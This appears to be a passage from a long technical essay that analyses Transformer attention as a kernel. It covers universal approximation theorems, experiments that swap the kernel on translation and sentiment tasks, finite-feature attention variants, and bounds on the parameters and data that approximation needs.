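A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number, often a measure of how similar they are. Kernels let simple methods solve harder problems. Suppose that points inside a circle belong to one class and points outside it to another. No straight line separates the classes, but a flat plane does if we replace each point $(x_1, x_2)$ with the three numbers

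$$\Phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2),$$

because the equation of the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, is linear in the new numbers. These numbers are the point's features, and the space they span is the feature space. The kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$ gives the inner product of two feature vectors without computing the features:

$$(x\cdot y)^2 = x_1^2y_1^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2 + x_2^2y_2^2 = \Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y).$$

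For the points (1, 2) and (3, 1), the dot product is 5 and its square is 25. The feature vectors are (1, 2.83, 4) and (9, 4.24, 1), and their inner product is 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25.

This feature space has three dimensions, but some kernels need infinitely many, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. Its example is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. The bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly it falls.

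Classical kernel theory is about Mercer kernels, which are symmetric and positive semidefinite. A kernel $\kappa$ is symmetric if swapping its two inputs doesn't change its value, and positive semidefinite if the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,\kappa(x_i, x_j)$ is nonnegative for all points $x_i$ and coefficients $c_i$. With such a kernel, the usual training problems are convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

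### The kernel inside attention

In attention, the kernel scores a query against a key before softmax normalizes the results. Wright and Gonzalez count the exponential as part of it:

$$\kappa(t, s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{(W^Q t)\cdot(W^K s)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the token that supplies the query and $s$ is the token that supplies the key. In the first section's numerical example, the kernel values were 2.72, 1.00 and 7.39, and dividing them by their sum gave the shares.

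This is not a Mercer kernel. It is asymmetric because the query and key matrices differ, so a verb can attend strongly to its subject while the subject attends only weakly to the verb. It is also indefinite, meaning the sum above can be negative. Suppose each token is a single number, and the weights turn $x$ into the query $x$ and the key $-x$. The tokens 1 and −1 then have a kernel value of 0.37 with themselves and 2.72 with each other. With coefficients 1 and −1, the sum is 0.37 + 0.37 − 2 × 2.72 = −4.70. Under a Mercer kernel, two tokens can never have a higher value with each other than each has with itself. Attention needs to allow this because a token often has to draw on tokens that are unlike it.

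Wright and Gonzalez therefore use a more general theory, in which the query side and the key side each have their own feature map. The features come from the power series of the exponential. With one entry per query and key, and leaving out the scaling,

$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \frac{q^2k^2}{2} + \frac{q^3k^3}{6} + \dots = \Phi(q)\cdot\Phi(k),\qquad \Phi(q) = \Bigl(1,\ q,\ \tfrac{q^2}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{q^3}{\sqrt6},\ \dots\Bigr).$$

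The list never ends, so the feature space is infinite-dimensional. With more entries, the features are all products of the entries, of every degree. A head with 64 entries has 64 features of degree one, 2,080 of degree two, 45,760 of degree three and 766,480 of degree four.

*ATLAS* (2025), which uses polynomial features to approximate this kernel, describes the infinite-dimensional version as a more powerful measure of similarity. How much more powerful it is depends on the size of the dot products. If the exponent is 1, the terms up to degree four add up to 2.708, close to the true value of 2.718. If it is 5, they add up to 65.4, less than half the true value of 148.4. For queries and keys of bounded length, a finite number of features is enough to approximate the kernel to any required accuracy, so performance can depend on how many features matter but not on there being infinitely many.

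The kernel view also comes with a representer theorem. A classical kernel method finds the function that best fits $n$ training examples, subject to a penalty on complicated functions. The search space is infinite-dimensional, but the representer theorem reduces the search to $n$ numbers $c_i$, because the best function always has the form $\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)$. Wright and Gonzalez prove a version for data with a response for every pair of query-side and key-side inputs. Under certain conditions, there is exactly one best pair of functions, one for each side, and the kernel values at the data points determine both.

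That theorem assumes fixed feature maps, but training a Transformer changes $W^Q$ and $W^K$ and therefore the kernel itself, so the theorem doesn't describe what training produces. Exact kernel methods also become slow on large datasets, because the time needed to find the coefficients grows with the cube of the number of examples. Wright and Gonzalez instead treat attention as a fixed-size network that approximates the ideal solution, and they prove a universal approximation theorem to show that such an approximation can be good.

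### A theorem about attention scores

Let $F(t, s)$ be any continuous function of a query-side input $t$ and a key-side input $s$, each from a closed and bounded set. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the theorem guarantees numbers $d$ and $m$, and networks $q_1,\dots,q_d$ and $k_1,\dots,k_d$ with one hidden layer of $m$ units, such that

$$\Bigl|\,F(t,s) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} q_\ell(t)\,k_\ell(s)\Bigr| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } t \text{ and } s .$$

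The sum is the dot product of a query and a key with $d$ entries each, so a head with large enough $d$ can approximate any continuous pattern of scores.

The proof first uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to approximate $F$ by a sum of products $\phi_\ell(t)\,\psi_\ell(s)$ of continuous functions. It then uses the classical universal approximation theorem to replace each $\phi_\ell$ and each $\psi_\ell$ with a network.

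For single numbers $t$ and $s$, the function $F(t,s) = (t-s)^2$ equals $t^2\cdot 1 + (-2t)\cdot s + 1\cdot s^2$, so it is the dot product of two vectors, $q(t)$ and $k(s)$, with three entries each. One entry each is not enough. If $F(t,s)$ were a single product $q(t)k(s)$, then $F(0,0)F(1,1)$ would equal $F(0,1)F(1,0)$, but the first is 0 and the second is 1.

The head dimension $d$ therefore has to grow with the difficulty of the function and the required accuracy, while in Yun and colleagues' theorem the head dimension stays at one and the number of layers grows. Wright and Gonzalez's theorem also covers only the scores of one head, not the output of a network. It requires a hidden layer before the queries and keys, but a Transformer computes them from the token's vector with a single matrix multiplication, so earlier feed-forward layers would have to serve as that hidden layer.

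In the proof, the dot product approximates the logarithm of the desired kernel, and the exponential only converts the result into a positive number. Other functions could also do this, which matters for interpreting the experiment.

### Infinite feature spaces, universal kernels and universal architectures

Kernel theory has its own definition of universality, which Ingo Steinwart introduced in 2001. A kernel on a closed and bounded set is universal if sums of the form $\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)$ can approximate every continuous function on that set. The kernel stays fixed, and only the points $x_i$ and the coefficients $c_i$ vary. The Gaussian kernel is universal, and so is the symmetric exponentiated product $e^{x\cdot y}$.

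A universal kernel on an interval must have an infinite-dimensional feature space. With only $D$ features, every such sum is a combination of the same $D$ functions, and these combinations can't approximate every continuous function. But infinite dimension is not enough. The kernel $(e^{xy} + e^{-xy})/2$ has infinitely many features, all of them even powers of $x$. Every sum therefore takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so none can approximate $f(x) = x$ on the interval from −1 to 1.

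A universal architecture needs neither property. Plain averaging is attention with the constant kernel $\kappa = 1$, whose feature space has a single dimension. Yet Jiao and colleagues proved that averaging can be part of a universal architecture, because the feed-forward layers do almost all of the approximation.

Wright and Gonzalez's theorem is about which kernels one head can produce when its query and key networks vary. This is different from universality in Steinwart's sense, which a fixed kernel can have without any learned queries or keys.

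### A frozen attention head as a kernel estimator

In one setting, attention works almost exactly like a classical method with a fixed kernel. In 1964, Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed to estimate a function from its values $y_i$ at known points $x_i$ by a weighted average:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa(x, x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i \kappa(x, x_i)} .$$

This is the attention formula, with the new point as the query, the known points as keys and the known outputs as values. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that softmax attention uses exactly the Gaussian kernel if all queries and keys have length 1. The usual division by $\sqrt d$ then corresponds to a bandwidth of $h = d^{1/4}$. For a head with 64 entries, the bandwidth is 2.83, more than the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length 1, so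 the largest weight would be at most 1.28 times the smallest. A trained model can concentrate the weight on fewer keys because its queries and keys can be longer.

This connection is the basis of Hsu and Lai's proof that a random, frozen attention head is universal through its prompt. The squared distance in the Gaussian kernel expands to

$$-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} = -\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}.$$

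The term with $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every known point, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The remaining terms form a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, which a dot product between a query and a key can reproduce. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for each prompt vector to make the dot product match this function.

The input token also attends to itself, which leaves one unwanted term. Hsu and Lai suppress it by adding a constant $\beta$ to the exponents of all the prompt tokens. With $\beta = 10$, the token's weight on itself shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 relative to its weights on the prompt tokens.

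Suppose the target is $f(x) = x^2$ and the prompt contains its values at 0, 0.5 and 1. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the estimate at $x = 0.4$ is 0.225, while the true value is 0.16. With eleven evenly spaced points and a bandwidth of 0.05, the estimate is 0.162.

This explains why a random head is universal. As in the classical definition, the kernel is fixed, and the prompt provides as many points and output values as the approximation needs. Kernel regression doesn't require a Gaussian kernel. It also works with kernels that give zero weight beyond a certain distance, and Santos and colleagues show that these correspond to sparse forms of attention. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts a threshold from each score, replaces negative results with zero, and picks the threshold so that the shares add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0 and 2, it gives shares of 0, 0 and 1, where softmax gives 0.245, 0.090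 and 0.665.

Some trained Transformers may work in a similar way. In *Learning Theory of Transformers*, Shi and Liao (2026) prove universality for a two-layer Transformer that averages the target's values at many fixed centres, using Gaussian-like weights that fall with distance. These centres are part of the network, not the prompt. When they trained Transformers on regression tasks, the attention weights became localized in this way. Language is a much harder case, and the best evidence there comes from changing the kernel.

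### The kernel swap

Wright and Gonzalez trained Transformers with five kernels, without changing the matrices that produce queries and keys. The kernels were the standard exponentiated dot product, a Gaussian kernel (which they call a radial basis function), an exponentiated intersection kernel, a quadratic kernel and plain distance. The intersection kernel compares a query and a key entry by entry, adds up the smaller number from each pair, and exponentiates the sum. The distance kernel increases as the query and key move apart, so the keys farthest from a token's query get the most weight.

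Two of the tasks were translation. The German-to-English task used IWSLT14, a collection of TED talk transcripts, and the English-to-French task used WMT14, a much larger collection of parliamentary proceedings, news and web text. The translation models had six layers in each half of the network. Their score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other two tasks used a tiny two-layer Transformer to classify sentences from film reviews, either as positive or negative (SST-2) or on a five-point scale (SST-5). The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds. Each head learns the numbers $c$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$.

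| Kernel | Formula | IWSLT14 (BLEU) | WMT14 (BLEU) | SST-2 (% correct) | SST-5 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated product | $e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt d}$ | 30.41 ± 0.03 | 35.11 ± 0.08 | 76.70 ± 0.36 | 39.44 ± 0.47 |
| Radial basis | $e^{-c\lVert q-k\rVert^2}$ | 30.32 ± 0.22 | 35.57 ± 0.20 | 74.24 ± 0.39 | 39.04 ± 0.62 |
| Exponentiated intersection | $e^{\sum_\ell \min(q_\ell,\,k_\ell)}$ | 30.84 ± 0.27 | 34.51 ± 0.17 | 74.90 ± 1.32 | 37.74 ± 0.48 |
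| Quadratic | $(q\cdot k/\sqrt d + \gamma)^2$ | 29.56 ± 0.19 | 34.54 ± 0.30 | 76.24 ± 0.65 | 39.34 ± 0.80 |
| Distance | $\tau\lVert q-k\rVert/\sqrt d$ | 19.45 ± 0.16 | 28.41 ± 0.26 | 76.78 ± 0.67 | 39.44 ± 1.33 |

On translation, the distance kernel did far worse than the other four, which were within about 1.3 points of one another. On sentiment, no kernel was clearly best. The standard kernel was first or second on every task, but never first outright.

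Wright and Gonzalez cautiously suggest that the infinite-dimensional feature space is partly responsible for the Transformer's performance, since the exponentiated kernels beat the quadratic one on translation. They also write that the standard kernel's consistency "may be experimental evidence for the practical usefulness of the universal approximation property".

The conclusion about infinite dimensions fits the smaller translation task but not the larger one, WMT14. There the quadratic kernel scored 34.54 and the exponentiated intersection kernel 34.51, although only the latter has an infinite-dimensional feature space. The radial basis kernel beat the intersection kernel by 1.06 points, nearly twice the 0.57 points by which the standard kernel beat the quadratic one. So the kernels with infinite-dimensional feature spaces differed from one another at least as much as they differed from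 the quadratic kernel.

### Why the quadratic kernel fell behind

The conclusion about universality holds only if the weaker kernels lack this property, but the quadratic kernel has it. Any continuous, nonnegative kernel $F$ has a continuous square root, so by Wright and Gonzalez's own theorem a dot product of queries and keys can approximate $\sqrt F$, and squaring the result approximates $F$. (The queries and keys can compensate for the constants $\sqrt d$ and $\gamma$.) If the dot product is within $\delta$ of $\sqrt F$, and $\sqrt F$ is never more than $M$, the error after squaring is at most $\delta(2M + \delta)$, which is about 0.008 for $M = 2$ and $\delta = 0.002$.

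The quadratic kernel can produce a value of exactly zero, which an exponential cannot. It is therefore at least as universal as the standard kernel in the theorem's sense, so something other than universality must explain why it does worse on translation.

The theorem lets the head dimension grow, but the experiment fixed it at 128 for IWSLT14, 64 for WMT14 and 16 for sentiment. At a fixed dimension, the two kernels differ. A quadratic kernel on vectors with $d$ entries has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ features, which is 2,145 for $d = 64$. Suppose $n$ queries must each give more than half of their weight to a different key. Then every diagonal entry in the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of weights exceeds the sum of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has rank $n$. The rank cannot exceed the number of features, so $n$ can be at most 2,145. The standard kernel has no such limit even when $d = 2$, because placing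 any number of queries and keys around a large enough circle makes each query give most of its weight to its own key.

This limit on the rank can't be the whole explanation. Wright and Gonzalez left out WMT14 sentences of more than 1,024 tokens, so a single sentence never reached it. A milder version of the same problem seems more plausible. At a fixed dimension, the quadratic kernel has trouble concentrating on one key among many. As an illustration, let every key be a random direction in 64 dimensions, and let a query point in the same direction as one of them. For the exponentiated product, suppose the exponent for that key is 10. The matching key then receives approximately these shares of the attention:

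| Kernel | 30 keys | 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Fourth power | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Exponentiated product | 0.997 | 0.91 |

Training could arrange the keys better than chance, so the quadratic kernel's real disadvantage is probably smaller. For sentences of ordinary length, a modest loss of focus would be consistent with a modest loss in BLEU. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the training settings may have suited the standard kernel best. A better-controlled experiment would vary the head dimension and tune each kernel separately.

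### Why the distance kernel failed

The distance kernel really does lack the property in the theorem. Take three queries and three keys, and suppose that each query should focus on its own key. Let $D_{ij}$ be the kernel value for query $i$ and key $j$, and let $S_i$ be the sum of the three values for query $i$. Number the queries so that $S_1$ is the largest sum. A detour from query 1 to key 1 by way of key 2 and query 3 cannot be shorter than the direct route. By the triangle inequality,

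$$D_{11} \le D_{12} + D_{32} + D_{31}.$$

Suppose every query gives less than one fifth of its weight to each wrong key. Query 1 then gives more than three fifths to its own key, so the left side is more than $\tfrac35 S_1$. The right side is less than $\tfrac15 S_1 + \tfrac25 S_3$, which is at most $\tfrac35 S_1$ because $S_1$ is the largest. This is a contradiction, so some query gives at least one fifth of its weight to a wrong key.

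This limit applies to every head dimension and every way of computing the queries and keys. If the queries are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each key is opposite its query and equally far from the centre, the right key gets half of the weight and each wrong key gets a quarter. With the standard kernel, an exponent of 5 for the right key and 0 for the other two is enough to give the right key 0.987 of the weight.

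A translation model often has to find the source word that a target word corresponds to, so the distance kernel's failure to focus is a natural explanation for its loss of 11 BLEU points on IWSLT14. Too few features cannot be the explanation, because the distance kernel also has an infinite-dimensional feature space and still did the worst by far. Its feature space is infinite-dimensional because, as Charles Micchelli proved in 1986, the matrix of distances between any $n$ distinct points has rank $n$.

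| Kernel | Feature space at a fixed head dimension | Kernels that a large enough head can approximate | WMT14 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated product | Infinite-dimensional | Every positive continuous one | 35.11 | 76.70 |
| Quadratic | Finite-dimensional | Every nonnegative continuous one | 34.54 | 76.24 |
| Distance | Infinite-dimensional | Only some | 28.41 | 76.78 |

Of these three kernels, only the distance kernel lacks universality, but that is a property of single heads, and a whole network of distance heads may still be universal. If every query has the same long vector and every key is zero, all the distances are equal, and the head computes a plain average. A network of distance heads can therefore do anything that a network of averaging heads can, and averaging is enough for universality under Jiao and colleagues' conditions. If the architecture's universality were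 what mattered, the distance kernel should not have done so badly, so its failure does not support universality as the explanation.

The sentiment results also count against universality of the single head. The distance kernel did as well as any other, scoring 76.78% on SST-2 and tying for first on SST-5. Sharp focus may be less useful for this task, because the sentiment model averages the vectors of all tokens before it classifies the sentence, and a review's tone usually depends on several words. Wright and Gonzalez suggest that the task may be too simple to need an infinite-dimensional feature space. The data were also too noisy to establish small differences.

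The experiment shows that the choice of kernel matters for translation, and that a kernel that cannot concentrate attention makes translation much worse. It doesn't show that universality matters, because neither kind of universality predicts which kernels do well. The ability to pick out one key among several predicts this much better, but picking out one key is only one of the countless patterns that a universal head can produce.

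### Finite kernels in language models

Other researchers have replaced the kernel for a practical reason. If a kernel has a finite feature map $\phi$, attention can do its sums in a different order:

$$\frac{\sum_j \bigl(\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)\bigr)\,v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)} = \frac{\phi(q)^{\mathsf T}\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\mathsf T}}{\phi(q)\cdot\sum_j \phi(k_j)} .$$

(The right side is the same output written as a row.) The sums on the right do not depend on the query, so the model can compute them once and use them for every token. The work then grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

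The simplest version, linear attention, has about as many features as a key has entries. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) shows that its basic form is the degree-one term of the power series for softmax attention, and notes that linear variants are usually less accurate than softmax. To test how much softmax's division by the sum contributes, Mongaras and Larson replaced the sum with the length of the output vector in language models with about 300 million parameters. The loss followed that of standard softmax almost exactly on three large text datasets. The exponential kernel seems to matter more than the exact normalization.

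Performer, from *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020), keeps the exponential kernel but approximates it with random features. Each feature has the form $e^{w\cdot x - \lVert x\rVert^2/2}$ for a random vector $w$, and the product of a query's feature and a key's feature equals $e^{q\cdot k}$ on average. The approximation needs many more features where attention is sharp. Kacham, Mirrokni and Zhong (2023) report in *PolySketchFormer* that the number of features has to grow exponentially with the squared length of the query and key vectors to keep the error small. They also found that language models with Performer's attention were clearly worse than models with exact softmax. Yet Abbasi and Hooshmand list Performer as a universal approximator.

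*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) reproduces a comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with kernelized attention matched softmax on tests of linguistic proficiency but consistently did worse on retrieval, which requires finding a particular piece of information in the input. This would be expected if the main weakness of kernels that need less compute is that they cannot focus on one key among many.

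A kernel with a finite-dimensional feature space can still work well enough. Kacham and colleagues trained models in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with the kernel $(q\cdot k)^p$ for even powers $p$. With $p = 4$ or higher, these models did about as well as softmax models at predicting text, at tasks with a few examples in the prompt, and at two synthetic tests that require copying or recalling earlier tokens. The kernel wasn't the only change, because they also normalized the queries and keys and added 1 to the denominator. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Transformers need an infinite-dimensional feature space. Santos and colleagues also report competitive results on language modelling with kernels that are zero beyond a certain distance. They used Memory Mosaics, an architecture that performs kernel regression explicitly.

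The feature map of the fourth-power kernel is finite but very large. Written out in full, it has $64^4$ entries, or about 16.8 million, for a head whose vectors have 64 entries. Kacham and colleagues therefore compress it with sketching, which approximates the inner products using far fewer features. On texts of 32,000 tokens, their small models trained twice as fast as models with an optimized version of softmax attention, and they saw no loss of quality.

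## How many parameters and how much data an approximation needs

Universality theorems allow a model to be as large as the target function requires. To explain why Transformers work so well, we must also assume that they reach a good approximation at practical sizes and with practical amounts of data. This assumption fails by an enormous margin for arbitrary continuous functions, but it could still hold for the functions that matter in practice if they are smooth enough or depend on few enough underlying quantities.

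### The cost of an arbitrary continuous function

The Transformer in Yun and colleagues' proof is a lookup table with an entry for every small cube of the input space. A passage of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers each has $dn$ coordinates, so there are $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cubes of width $\delta$. For eight tokens of four numbers each and a width of 0.1, that is $10^{32}$ cubes. The proof uses on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers, or about $8\times10^{32}$ in this example, while all of GPT-3 has fewer than $2\times10^{11}$ parameters. Without positional encoding, the 40,320 orderings of eight tokens can share entries, but that still leaves about $2\times10^{28}$ layers.

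Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. With 32 coordinates, halving the width of the cubes multiplies their number by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. An input to the smallest version of GPT-2 can have 786,432 coordinates (1,024 tokens of 768 numbers each), so a grid of width 0.1 would have $10^{786{,}432}$ cubes.

Yun and colleagues argue that no better construction can avoid the exponential growth. If we assume only that a function is continuous, its value in one cube is almost no help in predicting its values in distant cubes, so the model has to store them all. This argument assumes that each weight stores about one value, but a weight with unlimited precision can store far more, as in Ismailov's one-unit networks.

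*Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) deals with this possibility by using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points on which a family of models can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. The result covers functions that satisfy a Hölder condition,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\beta},\qquad 0 < \beta \le 1,$$

where $\beta = 1$ means that the slope is never more than $K$. To approximate all such functions within $\varepsilon$, a Transformer with layers of fixed size needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-D/4\beta}$ layers. For $D = 32$, $\beta = 1$ and an error of 0.1, that is $10^8$ layers, up to a constant factor. This is far fewer than $10^{32}$, but it is still exponential in $D$.

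### What smoothness and low dimension save

These bounds concern the hardest function in a class, so a narrower class can need far fewer parameters. Inside a cube of width $\delta$, a Hölder function changes by at most about $K\delta^\beta$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires roughly $(K/\varepsilon)^{D/\beta}$ cubes. If the function also has several derivatives, the model can store a polynomial for each cube instead of a constant, so the cubes can be larger. The same formula then holds with $\beta$ greater than 1. For $D = 32$, $K = 1$ and an error of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 16 reduces the number of cubes from $10^{32}$ to 100.

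The saving is smaller than it looks, because a polynomial of degree 15 in 32 variables has about 750 billion coefficients. Lai and Sun prove approximation theorems for standard Transformers and functions with any number of derivatives. They find that limiting the error at every input takes a larger model than limiting the average error. Nobody knows how smooth the functions behind language are. Adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer to a question, which suggests some of them change very sharply.

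Inputs may also vary in fewer ways than they have coordinates. A million-pixel photograph of a rotating object has a million coordinates, but if only the angle changes, one number determines the picture. The possible pictures then form a curve, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. Shi and Liao prove that a Transformer with two layers can approximate Hölder functions on data of intrinsic dimension $k$ with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-k/\beta}$ parameters. The depth stays fixed, but the number of heads and the number of blank tokens added to the input both grow at the same rate as the number of parameters.

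Shi and Liao also give explicit constants. Their bound for approximating a function of two inputs, with a slope of at most 1, to an error of 0.1 is about 814,000 parameters. For eight inputs, it is $8\times10^{20}$. These are upper bounds, so real requirements may be much lower, but the example shows that the exponent alone can be misleading.

*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) cites an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Even with this much lower dimension, $\varepsilon^{-20}$ is $10^{20}$ for an error of 0.1. Low dimension alone therefore doesn't make approximation feasible at practical sizes, and some further structure has to help.

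Composition is a plausible candidate. Suppose a function of 32 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It consists of 31 functions of two inputs each, and a grid for each needs only 100 cubes at a width of 0.1. Shi and Liao cite results showing that Transformers can exploit this kind of structure. Language has some of it, since words form phrases and phrases form sentences.

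### When there are too few heads

The number of attention heads can also determine whether an approximation needs few parameters or impossibly many. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies functions such as the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Each target function combines $r$ features, and each feature is the minimum of some smooth function over at least a quarter of the $n$ tokens.

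With $r$ heads, each head can find one feature. A single layer then reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ parameters, where $\gamma$ depends on the functions involved but not on $n$. With only $h < r$ heads of size $m$, the model needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-E}$ parameters, where

$$E = \frac{n/4 - h - r + 1}{(m+1)h + 1} - 1 .$$

Suppose there are four features, heads of size 2 and a list of 1,024 tokens. With three heads, $E = 250/10 - 1 = 24$, so an error of 0.1 requires $10^{24}$ parameters, up to a constant factor, but a fourth head removes this requirement.

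The proof shows that with too few heads, at least one feature has no head that focuses on it. Many lists differ in that feature, but attention compresses each list into only $mh$ numbers, so by the pigeonhole principle, two lists with clearly different targets must get almost identical vectors. The feed-forward layer then has to give very different outputs for almost identical inputs, which takes many units if the weights are bounded.

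The theorem assumes a single layer without layer normalization, weights no larger than 1, and features whose minima lie at different inputs. The bound also weakens quickly as heads get larger. With heads of size 64, a common choice, $E$ is only 0.28 in the same example. A single head can avoid the problem if it is large enough to copy the whole list, because the feed-forward layers can then do the remaining computation.

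In Yu and colleagues' experiments with a sum of four maxima, the error fell as they added heads, up to four, and then levelled off. With fewer than four heads, the error was larger for longer lists. They found similar thresholds at about 12 heads in a two-layer text-retrieval model and about 10 in a four-layer image classifier. Each added head also made these two models wider, so width may explain part of the improvement. When they repeated the sum-of-maxima experiment with a nearly constant total width, they saw the same trend.

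Transformers with three heads and Transformers with four heads are both universal approximators if their feed-forward layers can grow, so they differ only in approximation rate. That difference depends on whether the architecture suits the task.

### Experiments with smooth functions

Nath, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2024) conclude more broadly, in *Transformers are Expressive, But Are They Expressive Enough for Regression?*, that Transformers are bad at approximating smooth functions. Their theoretical argument starts from Yun and colleagues' layer count. For a function with a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, they calculate that the cubes can be at most 0.2 wide. A sequence of ten single-number tokens would then need on the order of $10\cdot5^{10}$ layers, or nearly 100 million.

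However, that is the number of layers in one particular construction, and other Transformers can use far fewer. A staircase needs more and more steps to approximate $f(x) = x$ more closely, but a residual connection copies $x$ exactly. Shi and Liao's construction needs only two layers, although they are wider.

Nath and colleagues also trained Transformers on 200,000 examples of functions built from logarithms, exponentials and polynomials. Some models predicted the output directly, and others predicted only which of five classes the output belonged to. A direct prediction counted as a failure if it was closer to the output of any other test example than to the correct output. With 15 layers, about 80% of the direct predictions failed, compared with about 30% of the classifications.

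The two failure rates aren't comparable, because the test for direct predictions is far stricter. If the outputs of the 20,000 test examples were single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring outputs would be 0.00005 apart, and a prediction that was off by 0.0001 would fail. With five classes, an error of 0.1 would often leave the output in the right class. Random guesses would fail the stricter test 99.995% of the time, so a failure rate of 80% could indicate quite accurate predictions.

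The metric may also explain why direct predictions failed less often when the functions had more outputs, even though predicting more numbers should be harder. With more outputs, the test examples lie further apart, so a larger error can still count as a success. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is strict, and also tried accepting a prediction if the correct output was among the four nearest to it. Most predictions still failed, as one would expect with 20,000 candidates.

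By an ordinary measure of error, however, a small Transformer can fit some continuous functions closely. Shi and Liao trained one with two layers to fit eight continuous functions on a circle at once, using 1,024 examples. Its normalized mean squared error was 0.0009, roughly a thousandth of the variation in the targets. A circle has only one dimension, so this doesn't show that Transformers can fit complicated functions of many inputs. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they generally can't approximate continuous functions. Even if a Transformer did fail to fit a function, the cause could be its training rather than its architecture.

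### Why a good approximation can still need too much data

If the functions behind language can be approximated with few parameters, training still has to find those approximations from examples. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) that this can take an enormous number of examples even when the number of parameters is small.

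They consider a function $f$ of $D$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. The function belongs to the class $U_\alpha$ if, for every number $W$, some ReLU network with at most $W$ nonzero weights comes within $W^{-\alpha}$ of $f$ at every input. The exponent $\alpha$ is the approximation rate. With $\alpha = 5$, cutting the error to a tenth takes only 1.6 times as many weights.

A learning method sees the exact values of $f$ at $N$ points, which it may choose at random, and returns an estimate $\hat f$. The integral from Yun and colleagues' theorem, known as the $L^p$ norm of $f - \hat f$, measures the error. For $p = 2$ this is the root mean squared error, and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest error at any input. Suppose that a method guarantees an error of at most $CN^{-b}$ for every $f$ in $U_\alpha$, with a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $N$ or $f$. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025),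 in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove that

$$b \;\le\; \frac1p + \frac1D\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2\rfloor} \;\le\; \frac1p + \frac1D .$$

Here $L \ge 3$ is the maximum number of layers in the approximating networks, and $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ is $L/2$ rounded down. The limit $1/p + 1/D$ holds however large $\alpha$ is. For $p = 2$ and $D = 100$, the exponent $b$ can't exceed 0.51, so reducing the error to a tenth takes at least about 91 times as many samples. If the error is instead measured by its largest value ($p = \infty$), $b$ can't exceed 0.01, and the same reduction takes at least $10^{100}$ times as many.

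The proof relies on gaps between the sample points. Wherever a method places $N$ points, at least half of the input space lies more than $\tfrac14N^{-1/D}$ from all of them, measured along the coordinate with the greatest difference. A narrow spike fits into such a gap. If every sample is zero, the function could be zero everywhere or have a spike pointing up or down. The method returns the same approximation in all three cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. The spike fills a volume of about $1/N$, so if its height is 1, its $L^p$ norm is about $N^{-1/p}$, which gives the term $1/p$. The other term comes from the fact that a narrow spike must also be low to belong to $U_\alpha$.

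Classical methods don't have this problem. If polynomials approximate a function at a certain rate, a method can achieve the same rate with about as many samples as the polynomials have coefficients. But a network can create a spike almost anywhere with a few weights. Allowing more layers makes these spikes easier to create and lowers Grohs and colleagues' limit on $b$.

Both papers are about ReLU networks, not Transformers. Transformers contain ReLU layers and can presumably create narrow spikes too, so a similar limit probably applies to them. But the theorem covers the worst function in a very broad class, and language may never require a function that is zero except for one spike in an unsampled gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that fast learning is impossible if all we know about a function is that networks approximate it well. To explain why Transformers learn from practical amounts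 of data, we therefore need to know more about the data or the training.

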